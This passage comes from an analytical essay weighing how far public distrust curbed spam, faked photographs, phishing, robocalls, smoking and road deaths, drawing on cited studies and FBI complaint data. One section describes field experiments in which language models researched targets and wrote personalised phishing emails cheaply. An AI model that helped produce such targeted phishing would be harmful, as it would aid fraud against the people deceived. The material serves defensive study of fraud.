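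Filtering acts on the message, which spammers can rewrite. When mail services began blacklisting computers that sent spam, spammers moved to botnets, which gave them a constant supply of unlisted machines. When filters began to recognise particular wording, spammers wrote software that made every message slightly different, and they sent more messages. Filters have worked, but somebody has to keep updating them.

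Sender authentication deals with forged addresses. Email's design lets a sender write almost anything in the "from" line. A bank can publish a list of the servers that send its mail, or add a digital signature that only it can produce, and the receiving server can reject mail that fails the check. This makes the bank harder to impersonate, but a spammer can still register a new domain and authenticate that one. Levchenko and colleagues found domains on sale in bulk for under $1 each. Criminals can also get a trusted company's servers to send their messages. Kaspersky found fraudsters abusing the feature that OpenAI's customers use to invite people to a team, so the spam came from genuine OpenAI addresses.

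Police and internet companies can also try to take down a botnet. Disconnecting individual computers achieves little, because a thousand infected machines sold for about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia. When a machine that relayed Storm's orders failed, the computers that depended on it switched to another. Kanich and colleagues estimated that Storm's own spam could infect 3,500 to 8,500 new computers a day. A lasting takedown therefore has to reach the master servers, which criminals tend to keep with hosting companies that charge more to resist complaints.

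Payment looked like the weakest point in the spam business. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software in the study, and one of them, in Azerbaijan, handled over 60%. A spammer can replace a domain or a web server cheaply and almost at once, but a new merchant account takes days or weeks, costs more in fees, and requires a bank that is willing to process risky sales. Since most Western customers pay through Visa or Mastercard, very few organisations would have to act to block these payments.

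Levchenko and colleagues proposed intervening at the banks but did not test it in this study. When they placed further orders over the next four months, many of the shops still used the same bank, but many others had switched. Blocking one bank would therefore not have closed every shop for good, though it might have made some unprofitable. Savage (2013), one of the same researchers, presented figures for the programmes that run such shops and pay spammers a commission. Direct costs took 70.8% of revenue and profit was 16.3%, so a rise of a quarter in direct costs would have eliminated the profit.

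### Why spam pays when almost nobody buys

It would be natural to expect spam to die out once people stopped believing it. *Priceless*, a later study of payments by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, starts from the observation that large-scale advertising of this kind makes no economic sense without buyers. The difficulty is how few buyers it needs. Sending spam is profitable whenever

**r × m > c**

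where r is the share of messages that lead to a sale, m is what the sender earns per sale, and c is the cost of sending one message.

The 28 attempted purchases in the Storm study came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Kanich and colleagues assumed that the spammer would keep about half, or $49. The table uses that figure to calculate how many messages a sender can afford per sale. It includes a paper letter for comparison, priced at the low end of the direct mail costs that Kanich and colleagues quote. The $1 price is invented.

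| Cost of sending | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| 25 cents per paper letter | 1 sale in about 200 letters |
| $80 per million emails (price of hiring a spammer) | 1 sale in about 610,000 emails |
| $1 per million emails | 1 sale in about 49 million emails |

Storm made one sale per 12.4 million emails. Anyone who had hired a botnet at the usual price would have paid more than $25,000 to earn about $1,400. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves, partly because its target addresses closely matched those of the spam that spread the botnet. The owners' main expense would then have been the wages of two or three good programmers, and sending an extra million messages would have cost them very little. If it had cost $1, the sales rate could have fallen to just over a quarter of Storm's before the sender lost money.

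A moderate rise in public distrust can put a dishonest advertiser who uses paper mail out of business, but a spammer may survive even when the public ignores all but one message in 12 million. Kanich and colleagues stress that they measured a single botnet and warn against applying their sales rate elsewhere. Whatever the exact rate, though, a spammer needs fewer sales per message to break even when sending is cheaper.

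The researchers' machines handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic. Across all of that traffic, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously. The study also followed two campaigns that disguised Storm's own software as an electronic postcard to get people to install it. Out of nearly 124 million messages, about 6,500 led to a visit to the researchers' imitation of the postcard site, and 541 led someone to run their harmless substitute for the software. If the software had been real, the newly infected computers could have sent spam to people who had ignored the original message.

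### What public distrust did about spam

Most of the harm from spam falls on people who buy nothing. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society lost about $100 for every dollar spammers and merchants earned. The true ratio is probably higher, since the costs are for one country and the revenue is for the whole world. They add that the costs would have been much higher if firms hadn't invested in anti-spam technology.

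If distrust had stopped half of the remaining customers from buying, the merchants would have lost about $100 million a year. But unless that loss had persuaded spammers to quit, almost all of the $20 billion cost would have remained, because mail companies would still have needed filters and people would still have had junk to delete.

Americans were already wary of spam when the problem was growing. In a 2003 Pew survey, as reported by MediaPost, 86% of email users said they usually deleted spam immediately. People had become a little more careful by 2007. The share who had ever clicked on a link in spam for more information fell from 33% in 2003 to 23% in 2007, and the share who had bought something from an unsolicited email fell from 7% to 4%. The drop in buyers is small for a survey with a margin of error of three percentage points, and Pew Research Center noted that not all of the purchases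 in the 2003 figure came from pure spam. Even if the drop was real, a spammer with a botnet could easily have made up for it by sending 75% more messages.

It is also hard to credit distrust for people being less bothered by spam. The share of internet users who called it a big problem fell from 25% to 18% over the same period, even though more email users said they were receiving more of it. Pew Research Center thought that people had learned to handle spam better and that fewer of them were receiving pornographic spam, the kind they hated most. By 2007, 71% used filters that their email provider or employer supplied. In Internet News' *Americans Learning to Live With Spam Agita*, Deborah Fallows, who worked on the surveys, suggested that people might be getting used to spam, or resigned to it, as they are to air pollution and crowded roads.

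Distrust also did harm. In 2007, 55% of email users said spam had made them less trusting of email in general, about the same as in 2003, and 19% said they used email less because of spam. This suspicion was general, so people also trusted honest mail less.

Public distrust is probably a large part of why so few people bought from the spam they saw. Mail companies and the people who maintained blacklists were mainly responsible for keeping spam out of inboxes, but the public helped by reporting it. One of the collections of spam links that Levchenko and colleagues used contained 10.7 million from messages that people had identified as spam. A mail company that receives a report can block the same message for millions of customers, so reporting spam can protect far more people than ignoring it.

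### Faked photographs before Photoshop

*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) describes how photographers altered pictures from the beginning. Early cameras couldn't capture a landscape and a bright sky in the same exposure, so photographers combined two negatives and often reused the same sky. Other alterations were meant to deceive. William Mumler sold portraits that used multiple exposures to show ghosts beside the living, and he seems to have convinced a significant part of the public. In 1869, after Mumler's trial, the New York World asked who could trust a photograph from then on.

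Two years later the Paris photographer Eugène Appert produced a series on the crimes of the Commune, the revolutionary government that had briefly held the city. He photographed the streets after the fighting, posed actors separately, replaced their heads with those of real Communards, and hid the joins with paint. The pictures carried dates and names and sold widely as prints and postcards. In the 1930s a historian recognized that the scenes were staged but still thought the photographs were unedited.

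American and European newspapers then began to alter photographs routinely. In 1884 the writer Stephen Horgan claimed that newspapers altered every photograph to some degree before printing it, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody fakes." Film-makers used toy boats to recreate naval battles from the Spanish-American War. In the 1920s the New York Evening Graphic illustrated scandals with pictures assembled from separate photographs.

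This order of events counts against the theory that public distrust solved the problem. Newspaper readers had a clear warning in 1869 that photographs could be faked, but newspapers went on faking pictures for about another 50 years. Perhaps the warning reached too few people, or readers enjoyed the pictures and didn't much care that they were fake.

### Professional rules and the trust they support

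Habgood-Coote, drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, credits the change mainly to journalists. In the 1880s reporters often made up details to add colour to a story, and "fake" was a neutral name for this technique. By the late 1890s they were presenting themselves as professionals who reported facts, and "fake" had become an insult. News photographers later did much the same, pointing to the camera's objectivity, publicly committing themselves to the truth, and using "fakers" for colleagues who manipulated pictures. Manipulation became less common after the 1930s, although artists, satirists and propagandists continued to use it.

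Habgood-Coote uses this history to answer the philosopher Regina Rini. Rini argues that video has so far let people see an event almost for themselves, without having to trust whoever filmed it. Once convincing deepfakes exist, Rini says, viewers must trust the maker, and video can no longer serve as an independent check on what people say. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers have always relied on other people. They rely on those who take, edit and publish news photographs, and on the rules those people follow, just as someone reading a thermometer relies on the people who designed, built and maintained it, even without knowing who they are. Deceptive deepfakes break those rules and make recordings less reliable, but on this view they don't turn video into a new kind of evidence.

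The same explanation applies to the early years of digital editing. In 1985 Whole Earth Review ran a doctored picture of a UFO on its cover and announced there that digital retouching meant the end of photography as evidence. The technology made faking easy, but news photographs kept much of their authority. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who explains that in work where photographs serve as evidence, manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished."

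*Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, by the philosopher Matthew Crippen, describes several punishments for doctoring photographs. Reuters fired an editor after it published altered pictures by a freelance photographer. Fox News apologised for combining photographs in a way that made protests in Seattle in 2020 look more threatening. Two Indian police officers lost their jobs after faking a picture of themselves on the summit of Everest. Public anger contributed to some of these outcomes, as it did after Time darkened its cover photograph of O.J. Simpson in 1994, but employers had the power to dismiss people.

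This explanation of what happened in newsrooms is persuasive, but it is harder to say how much faking declined. Habgood-Coote describes practices and doesn't count doctored pictures before or after the change, so there are no figures comparable to those for spam. Faking declined among people with professional reputations to protect. Propagandists had no such reputations, and editing software later let millions of amateurs, whom no editor could dismiss, use the same techniques.

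### Would fakes lose their force if people stopped believing pictures?

Crippen puts more hope in the public. He argues that a deepfake does harm largely because people presume that anything resembling a photograph shows something that happened. He illustrates this with a small experiment in which people said that two paintings of Jesus depicted Jesus, but mostly tried to name the actors when they saw stills from two films about him. People treat a painting as a product of the imagination and a photograph as a trace of someone who stood in front of the camera.

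If deepfakes become so common that people stop presuming realistic images show real events, Crippen expects much of the harm to fade. Viewers would treat a realistic image the way earlier newspaper readers treated an etching, which might or might not show a real event. He recalls that classmates at school made a newspaper suggesting he was involved in prostitution. It hurt him only a little because nobody believed it. A lie works only if people generally expect the truth, so liars would lose much of their advantage if everyone knew that fakes were common.

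The argument is plausible for a single false claim about a public figure, but general suspicion also makes people reject genuine pictures. Suppose someone sees 90 genuine pictures and 10 fakes, and believes 95% of each. On average, this person accepts nine or ten fakes and rejects four or five genuine pictures, about 14 errors in total. If the same person becomes suspicious and believes only half of each, they accept only five fakes but reject 45 genuine pictures, which raises the total to 50 errors. To accept fewer fakes without rejecting more genuine pictures, viewers would need discernment, the ability to tell true from false.

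This kind of suspicion would also increase the liar's dividend. Crippen cites an official in Cameroon who claimed that a video of soldiers killing civilians was fake. He notes that such denials are older than deepfakes, and he expects people to keep trusting some images, such as those from highly trusted news sources. But this exception depends on newsrooms continuing to check their pictures, which brings his account closer to Habgood-Coote's.

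Neither philosopher tests how often ordinary viewers can spot an edited photograph, though their disagreement depends partly on this. Viewers who could reliably spot edits would have less need for either professional rules or general doubt. The historical cases suggest that looking closely is a weak defence. Mumler's customers looked closely at his ghost photographs, and the historian who examined Appert's pictures had about 60 years of hindsight.

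Retouched pictures of bodies are a difficult case for Crippen's hope. Retouching is well known, and people have criticised influencers for years for spreading unrealistic ideals, but he concedes that the criticism hasn't been serious enough to stop the practice. Knowing about the retouching may not protect viewers either, because someone can believe a label saying that a picture has been altered and still feel worse about their own body. Experiments on viewers could test whether labels help, but Crippen's argument about belief can't settle it. He also accepts that sexual deepfakes would remain wrong in a more sceptical world, although he expects them to do less damage.

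Public distrust played a supporting part in reducing the harm from doctored photographs. It gave newspapers a reason to value a reputation for honesty, and it made readers care where a picture came from. Faking declined after journalists became less willing to tolerate it from one another, and mostly only in the places where they had control. The public's share of the credit is less certain than it is for spam, because nobody in this debate offers before-and-after figures from which to estimate it.

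Mail companies and newspapers also stood between the people who made spam or doctored photographs and the people who might believe them, and had reasons to keep the deception out. Many deepfakes face no such barrier, because a video can pass from phone to phone without an editor seeing it. Habgood-Coote suggests that online communities could enforce their own rules, and cites the Black feminists who used a shared hashtag in 2014 to expose Twitter accounts posing as Black people. He also suggests banning deepfake forums from mainstream sites and removing the financial rewards for deepfake pornography. Another of his suggestions, taking down open-source tools for making deepfakes, would be prevention rather than adaptation.

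## Phishing and online fraud: training trials and loss figures

Phishing means sending messages that appear to come from someone the recipient trusts, such as a bank or an employer, to get passwords, personal details or money. People often say that phishing, like spam, became less harmful once the public learned to distrust it. Filters stop a lot of both, but phishing is a better test of public distrust, because spam mostly burdens people who ignore it. Phishing mainly hurts people who believe it and the organisations they work for, so if wariness protects people from any online harm, it should protect them from phishing.

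Employers have spent years trying to teach that wariness, and a few have let researchers run randomised trials of the teaching.

### Fewer complaints, larger losses

Complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) about phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to almost 300,000 in 2023, then fell by more than a third. Losses fell between 2019 and 2023 and then rose. The table uses figures from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and includes three related crimes.

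| Crime type | Complaints 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Losses 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 | $18.7m | $70.0m | $215.8m |
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 | $2.95bn | $2.77bn | $3.05bn |
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 | $394m | $406m | $798m |
| Fake technical support | 37,560 | 36,002 | 47,794 | $925m | $1.46bn | $2.13bn |

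The average reported loss per phishing complaint rose from about $63 in 2023 to about $1,127 in 2025. Complaints fell while reported losses rose, so neither figure alone is enough to judge whether phishing is getting worse.

IC3 counts complaints, and most phishing messages never lead to one. Someone who recognises a fake and deletes it has little reason to tell the FBI, so the count can fall because fewer messages arrive or because people are too used to them to report them. Some people file twice, but many victims never file, and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, thinks reported losses are probably only a fraction of true losses. A few very large thefts can also raise a year's total even when most victims lose little.

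The categories also hide some of the damage from phishing, because each complaint gets only one crime type. If a criminal uses a phishing email to get the password to a supplier's mailbox, then sends a customer a false invoice from it, the FBI may well count the loss as business email compromise, the crime of tricking organisations into sending payments to the wrong account. Reported losses in that category were 14 times those for phishing in 2025.

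The totals don't depend on how complaints are categorized, though they still depend on who reports. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Reported losses rose 26% to $20.9 billion, about 85% of it from fraud. Some of the increase may be due to people becoming more willing to report. The figures don't show what share of Americans fell for a scam, but they don't support the idea that online fraud has declined.

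### What training did for 19,789 hospital employees

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails. An employee who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake and how to avoid it. The industry calls this embedded training, and it is probably the closest everyday practice to the policy of exposing people to harmless fakes so that they learn to doubt harmful ones.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Between January and October 2023 the centre ran eight monthly rounds of fake phishing, using ten different emails, on 19,789 employees. It assigned them at random to five groups of just under 4,000. One group got no training, and its members saw only an error page if they clicked. The other four got different kinds of training page:

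- general advice to read;
- a general question-and-answer exercise;
- advice about the email that had just fooled them;
- a question-and-answer exercise about that email.

Employees also received the emails in different orders, so that a run of easy or difficult ones wouldn't distort the comparison.

Training helped only slightly. It lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% and the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. The table shows six of the ten emails.

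| Subject of the email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked (range over four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training made the largest relative difference to the login email, which very few people fell for even without training. It had almost no effect on how many people fell for the vacation email, and criminals can choose to send emails of that kind.

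Criminals also often need only one victim. If an email that fools 10% of employees reaches 50 of them, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If training cuts the rate from 10% to 8.3%, that chance is still 98.7%. In the trial, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven fake emails and clicked on the eighth.

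These rates measure what happens after an email arrives. The centre set its mail system to let the test messages through, so the results don't show how many similar emails a filter would have stopped. They also measure clicks, and not everyone who clicks goes on to enter a password.

### Why so few people learned anything

The effect may be small because hardly anyone read the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the kind of page, between 37% and 51% lasted no measurable time, although software that blocks tracking may account for some of these. Employees completed only 24% of sessions. They were no less likely to complete a repeat session than a first one, so Ho and colleagues doubt that they had grown tired of the training. More likely, employees who had clicked on a link, such as one about parking fines, wanted to get back to work.

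Embedded training also misses most of the people who might need it. In a typical round, about one employee in ten clicked, so nine in ten got no lesson, including many who would be fooled later.

Employees who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than colleagues who were offered the same kind of exercise but didn't complete it. This comparison isn't random, because the trial randomly assigned who was offered an exercise but employees chose whether to finish it. People who stay to answer every question after making a mistake may be more careful, and might have clicked less anyway.

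Ho and colleagues partly answer this objection. If the exercises seemed to work only because careful people finished them, people who finished the plain reading pages should have done better too, and they didn't. This is some evidence that the exercises taught people something, but it isn't conclusive. Finishing a reading page took only a click, while finishing an exercise meant answering all the questions, so different kinds of people probably finished each. Even if the whole 19% came from learning and every employee finished the exercise, more than a quarter of them would still fall for the vacation email.

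The hospital's compulsory annual security course looked no better than the embedded training. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken the course and how likely they were to click on a phishing link. If the course worked, and its lessons faded with time as earlier research suggests, people who had just taken it should have clicked less than people who had taken it a year before. This evidence is weaker than the trial of embedded training because the study had no group that was excused from the course.

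### Why earlier studies were more encouraging

An earlier study at a larger company found a worse result. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a firm in logistics, finance, transport and IT that sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one, and the other half did not. The half with training clicked 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for the half without. The gap was wider for dangerous actions, such as entering a password, at 2,730 against 2,155.

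A questionnaire suggests one possible reason why advice might make people more careless. Among those who remembered the training page, 43% said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 people approached completed the questionnaire, so this is only weak evidence. Reading the page was also voluntary, so the trial did not test compulsory training.

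Many older studies reported clear benefits from training. In some, laboratory volunteers spent as long as 15 minutes on it, which few of the hospital's employees would have done. Others found that a company's staff clicked less over time, but had no true control group to show what would have happened without training. If the San Diego hospital had sent the vacation email first and the password email last, clicks among its untrained staff would have fallen from 31% to under 2%. Without a control group, a manager might have credited training for such a drop.

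The disagreement is therefore mostly about method. An older randomised trial by Deanna Caputo and colleagues, with three rounds of fake emails, found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) by Lain, Jost and colleagues, a smaller follow-up to the 15-month study, found a small benefit from training. But employees who were only sent an email warning them of consequences if they failed again did just as well. Ho and colleagues take this to mean that the main benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists.

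Data from ordinary training programmes can also mislead because only people who click get trained. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 19,341 university employees over 17 rounds of fake phishing. People who clicked in one round clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, such as technical skills or job pressures, so it overstates any harm from the training. After adjusting for such differences, Hydari and colleagues found that a click and the lesson after it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

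The effect depended on what the page contained. Pages that explained how phishing plays on emotions and mental shortcuts, or that urged people to report suspicious mail, largely removed the tendency to click again. Better-designed training may therefore do more than the usual kind, although employees did not receive these pages at random. The results so far justify low expectations of the training employers commonly buy.

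### Phishing emails written by AI

Until recently, criminals had to either send one crude message to millions of people or spend time researching a single victim. Language models can research each person on a list and write a message for them.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test, a field experiment on about 7,700 people at a university. The researchers started with only email addresses and used software to search the web for each one and read the first five results. Language models running on the researchers' own machines then picked out the information about that person, summarised it in a short profile and wrote an email based on it. For comparison, the researchers sent other people generic phishing emails, some written by people and some by a model, and sent a randomly chosen group personal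 emails written by hand.

The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for AI-personalised emails and 24.2% for hand-personalised emails. Whether a person or a model wrote the generic emails made little difference. The AI's advantage came from personalisation, which cost about $0.03 per email. The increase over generic phishing is given as 2.74 times in the paper and 2.4 times in *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. The rounded click rates give about 2.6.

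The 10% figure may be a low estimate of what criminals could achieve. The researchers used simple models that anyone can run at home and made little effort to refine them. According to BIFOLD, all the participants had received security training and knew in advance that they were in a study. Because everyone had been trained, the experiment can't show whether training helped.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller trial, in which 54% of people who received personalized AI-written emails clicked, compared with 54% of those who received emails written by human experts and 12% of a control group. The trial split 101 participants into four groups of only about 25 people each, so the true rate behind a figure of 54% could easily be 20 points higher or lower. The direction of the result agrees with the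 larger trial, but the equal click rates for AI and experts may be due to chance.

Sending a million AI-personalised emails would cost $30,000, or three cents each, whereas hiring a spammer in 2008 cost about $80 per million. If both kinds reached the inbox, generic messages would bring far more clicks per dollar. Personalisation is worth the cost when a criminal has a limited list of targets, such as the staff of one company, or when filters catch mass mailings because so many copies look alike. In those cases, a criminal who once had to research a few executives by hand can now send a personalised email to everyone who works for them.

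### AI in the FBI's figures, and cloned voices

The FBI's 2025 report is its first with a section on AI. It lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of those losses. Criminals use chat programs to carry on thousands of conversations with potential investors, and use fake videos of celebrities and executives to promote the schemes.

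SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), an article in the security trade press, calls the $893 million a minimum, because many victims can't tell that AI was involved. That is very likely true of phishing. Only 803 of the 191,561 phishing complaints mention AI, but a victim can't tell from a well-written email whether a person or AI wrote it. The figure may also include some fraud that AI did little to cause, because the FBI applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI. That could cover a conventional scam selling shares in a fake AI company. There is only one year of such data so far, which is too little to show a trend.

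Fraudsters use cloned voices in two kinds of fraud. In a distress scam, a parent or grandparent gets a call from what sounds like a relative in trouble who needs money at once. Victims reported losing over $5 million to such calls in 2025. In fraud against companies, a caller who sounds like the chief executive asks for a payment or backs up a false email. The FBI puts AI-related losses from business email compromise at $30 million, but that figure covers AI-written emails as well as cloned voices.

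These sums are small compared with the $3 billion that business email compromise cost overall, and most of that fraud may not need AI. General suspicion is a poor defence against distress scams, because a parent who hangs up on every frightened caller will sometimes hang up on their own child.

### Protection that works when people are fooled

Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with limited money would probably get more from technical measures than from training. They mention hardware login keys and password managers, though they didn't test either.

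A security key is a small device that holds a separate secret for each website. At login, the site sends a random number, the browser gives the key the site's address, and the key signs the number with that site's secret. A fake site at a slightly different address can't get a signature that the real site would accept, even if the employee is completely fooled. A passkey works the same way but is usually stored on a phone or computer.

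Older extra checks lack this property. If a bank texts a customer a six-digit code, the customer can type it into a fake page, and the criminal can enter it on the real one seconds later. A password manager gives partial protection. It fills in a password only at the correct address, but an impatient user can copy it into a fake page by hand.

Ho and colleagues note that keys also bring practical difficulties. If a company lets people log in with a password when they lose a key, criminals can bypass the key the same way. A key can't stop someone from opening an infected attachment or willingly paying a false invoice.

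For payments, the equivalent is the rule of calling back on a number the company already has. A good call-back relies on the number rather than the voice, so it still works against a criminal who can imitate the finance director but can't answer the director's phone. SecureWorld warns that voice cloning has made call-backs unreliable, but this shows only that a familiar voice no longer proves who is speaking. The rule fails if the employee uses a number from the suspicious message, or if the criminal has persuaded a phone company to transfer the real number to another handset, which is known as a SIM swap. IC3 received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, slightly fewer than two years earlier.

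Delaying payments helps because stolen money is easiest to recover before it moves on. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, an IC3 team asks the banks involved to freeze it. The team did this in 3,900 cases in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take, or 58%. These were cases where freezing seemed possible, so the rate doesn't apply to fraud in general. If a bank holds a first payment to an unfamiliar account for a day, the victim has an extra day to notice the fraud, but the delay also annoys customers making honest payments.

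A case from Oregon shows how little a fraud victim may need to do. In April 2025 a city government office sent more than $6 million to a criminal's account. The month before, the FBI had asked for a freeze on the same account after a house buyer in Missouri reported a fraud. Because of that request, the receiving bank asked the sending bank whether the city's payment instructions were genuine. They weren't, and the sending bank recalled the money.

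Employees can help their company detect phishing by reporting it. In a 15-month study at one company, Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. About a tenth of the reports on simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes, and employees kept reporting throughout the study. During the last five months, their reports identified 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department to assess about three by hand every two days.

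The same study tested a warning at the top of suspicious emails. People without warnings clicked 3,964 times, while equally large groups clicked 1,427 times with a short warning and 1,289 times with a detailed one. This reduction of about two thirds is much larger than any effect of training, probably because people see the warning as they decide whether to click. The result may overstate how well warnings work in ordinary use, because the company put them only on its own fake emails and employees could have learned that a warning always meant a test. Real filters also flag legitimate mail, so people may start to ignore the warnings.

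Most of these defences do not stop investment fraud, the costliest kind. Victims often believe for weeks or months that they are dealing with a friend or adviser, and they log in and pay of their own accord. More than half of the losses reported to IC3 in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, and cryptocurrency payments, unlike bank wires, usually cannot be recalled. The FBI has therefore begun to look for victims while the fraud is still going on. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, and it estimates that this saved them $226 million. When the FBI contacted them, 78% did not know they were being scammed.

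## Harms that public knowledge did not end: unwanted calls, smoking, road deaths and leaded petrol

Trained employees still fall for phishing because a good fake looks like ordinary email. Unwanted calls, smoking, road traffic and leaded petrol kept causing harm for other reasons, and in each case somebody had to do more than warn the public.

### Unwanted calls

Americans widely distrust calls from strangers. Pew Research Center's *The Challenges of Contact Tracing as U.S. Battles COVID-19* (2020) reports that most don't generally answer their mobile phones when an unknown number calls. The extract in beSpacific's *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* puts the share at eight in ten, including 67% who check for a voicemail and 14% who ignore any voicemail too. In an international YouGov survey, only 13% of Americans said they often answer such calls, compared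 with 32% of people in India.

People refuse all calls from unknown numbers because they have no good way to pick out the bad ones. The number displayed is usually the only information they have before they answer. Internet telephony made calls almost free and let callers choose which number to display, and for years phone companies passed that number along without checking it. A fraudster abroad could therefore appear to be calling from the victim's own town or bank.

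This makes it harder for honest callers to reach people. In 2020, health departments were phoning people who had been near someone with COVID-19 to ask them to stay at home. If 100 such people had the habits Pew described, about 19 would have picked up, 67 would have checked for a message later, and 14 would have done neither. Even a few hours' delay matters when the person may be infecting others. Pew Research Center presented these habits as a difficulty for contact tracing, though they were self-reported and actual answer rates may have been different. More recently, ConsumerAffairs reported a survey in which 66% of Americans said they had missed an important call. This is weak evidence because the survey came from Cloaked, a company that sells privacy tools.

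Unwanted calls continued after people stopped answering them. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion automated calls in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024, including wanted ones such as appointment reminders. As with spam, each attempt costs so little that a caller can profit even if nearly everyone hangs up.

The institutional defences have only partly worked. The United States opened a national Do Not Call Registry in 2003, but it stops only callers who obey the law. Since 2021, large American phone companies have also had to sign calls digitally. The company where a call starts confirms whether the caller has a right to use the number, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. This makes it harder to fake a call from a bank's number. But older parts of the network can't carry the signature, and a fraudster can rent a real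 number and get a valid signature for it. If the system becomes more reliable, people may be able to answer calls from strangers again, because phone companies will have sorted the calls for them.

### Smoking

A non-smoker loses nothing by refusing a cigarette, and for decades few dangers have had stronger evidence behind them than smoking. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published their study linking smoking to lung cancer in the British Medical Journal in 1950. The Royal College of Physicians warned the British public in 1962, and the US Surgeon General warned Americans in 1964. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% by 1968.

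Smoking fell much more slowly than that belief spread. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 42.4% of American adults smoked in 1965, 37.1% in 1974, 25.5% in 1990 and 11.6% in 2022. Bernardi and colleagues cite the fall in British smoking as an example of adaptation, but note that society took decades to act after the consequences were widely understood.

Addiction accounts for part of the delay. In 2015, 68% of American smokers told the CDC that they wanted to stop and 55% had tried in the past year, but only about 7% had recently succeeded. Most smokers start young, and the worst diseases come decades later. By the time their own health gives them a reason to believe the warnings, quitting is hard and much of the damage is done.

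The tobacco companies also worked to keep people unsure. In January 1954 they published a statement in more than 400 American newspapers disputing that the evidence was conclusive and promising to pay for research. One of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." A smoker who wanted to continue only had to hear that scientists disagreed, not be persuaded that cigarettes were safe. In 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for decades.

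Governments acted slowly. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, and American broadcasters carried their last cigarette advertisements at the start of 1971. England made workplaces and pubs smoke-free only in 2007, 57 years after Doll and Hill's paper. Taxes are probably the measure best supported by evidence. The World Health Organization's rule of thumb is that a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by about 4% in rich countries. Taxes work on people who already know the risk, and especially well on teenagers, who have little money and are not yet addicted.

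Knowledge still deserves a good share of the credit for the fall in smoking. American smoking began to fall soon after the Surgeon General's report, before most of the strong laws, and doctors, who knew the evidence best, quit sooner than their patients. Voters who thought smoking harmless would probably not have accepted the taxes and bans. But without those measures, many more people would have kept smoking for much longer, and knowledge did little to protect people who breathed someone else's smoke at work.

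### Pedestrian deaths in Britain

Bernardi and colleagues' other British example is the fall in collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. British records go back far enough to separate the effect of caution from some other causes.

The wartime blackout changed road conditions but not people's knowledge that cars were dangerous. The transport minister told Parliament that 554 people died in road accidents in Great Britain in September 1938, and 1,130 in September 1939, when the street lights were off and headlamps dimmed, according to Hansard (1939), the official record of debates. The yearly total later reached 9,169. UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout* gives the year as 1940, but the table in Hansard (1946) puts it in 1941.

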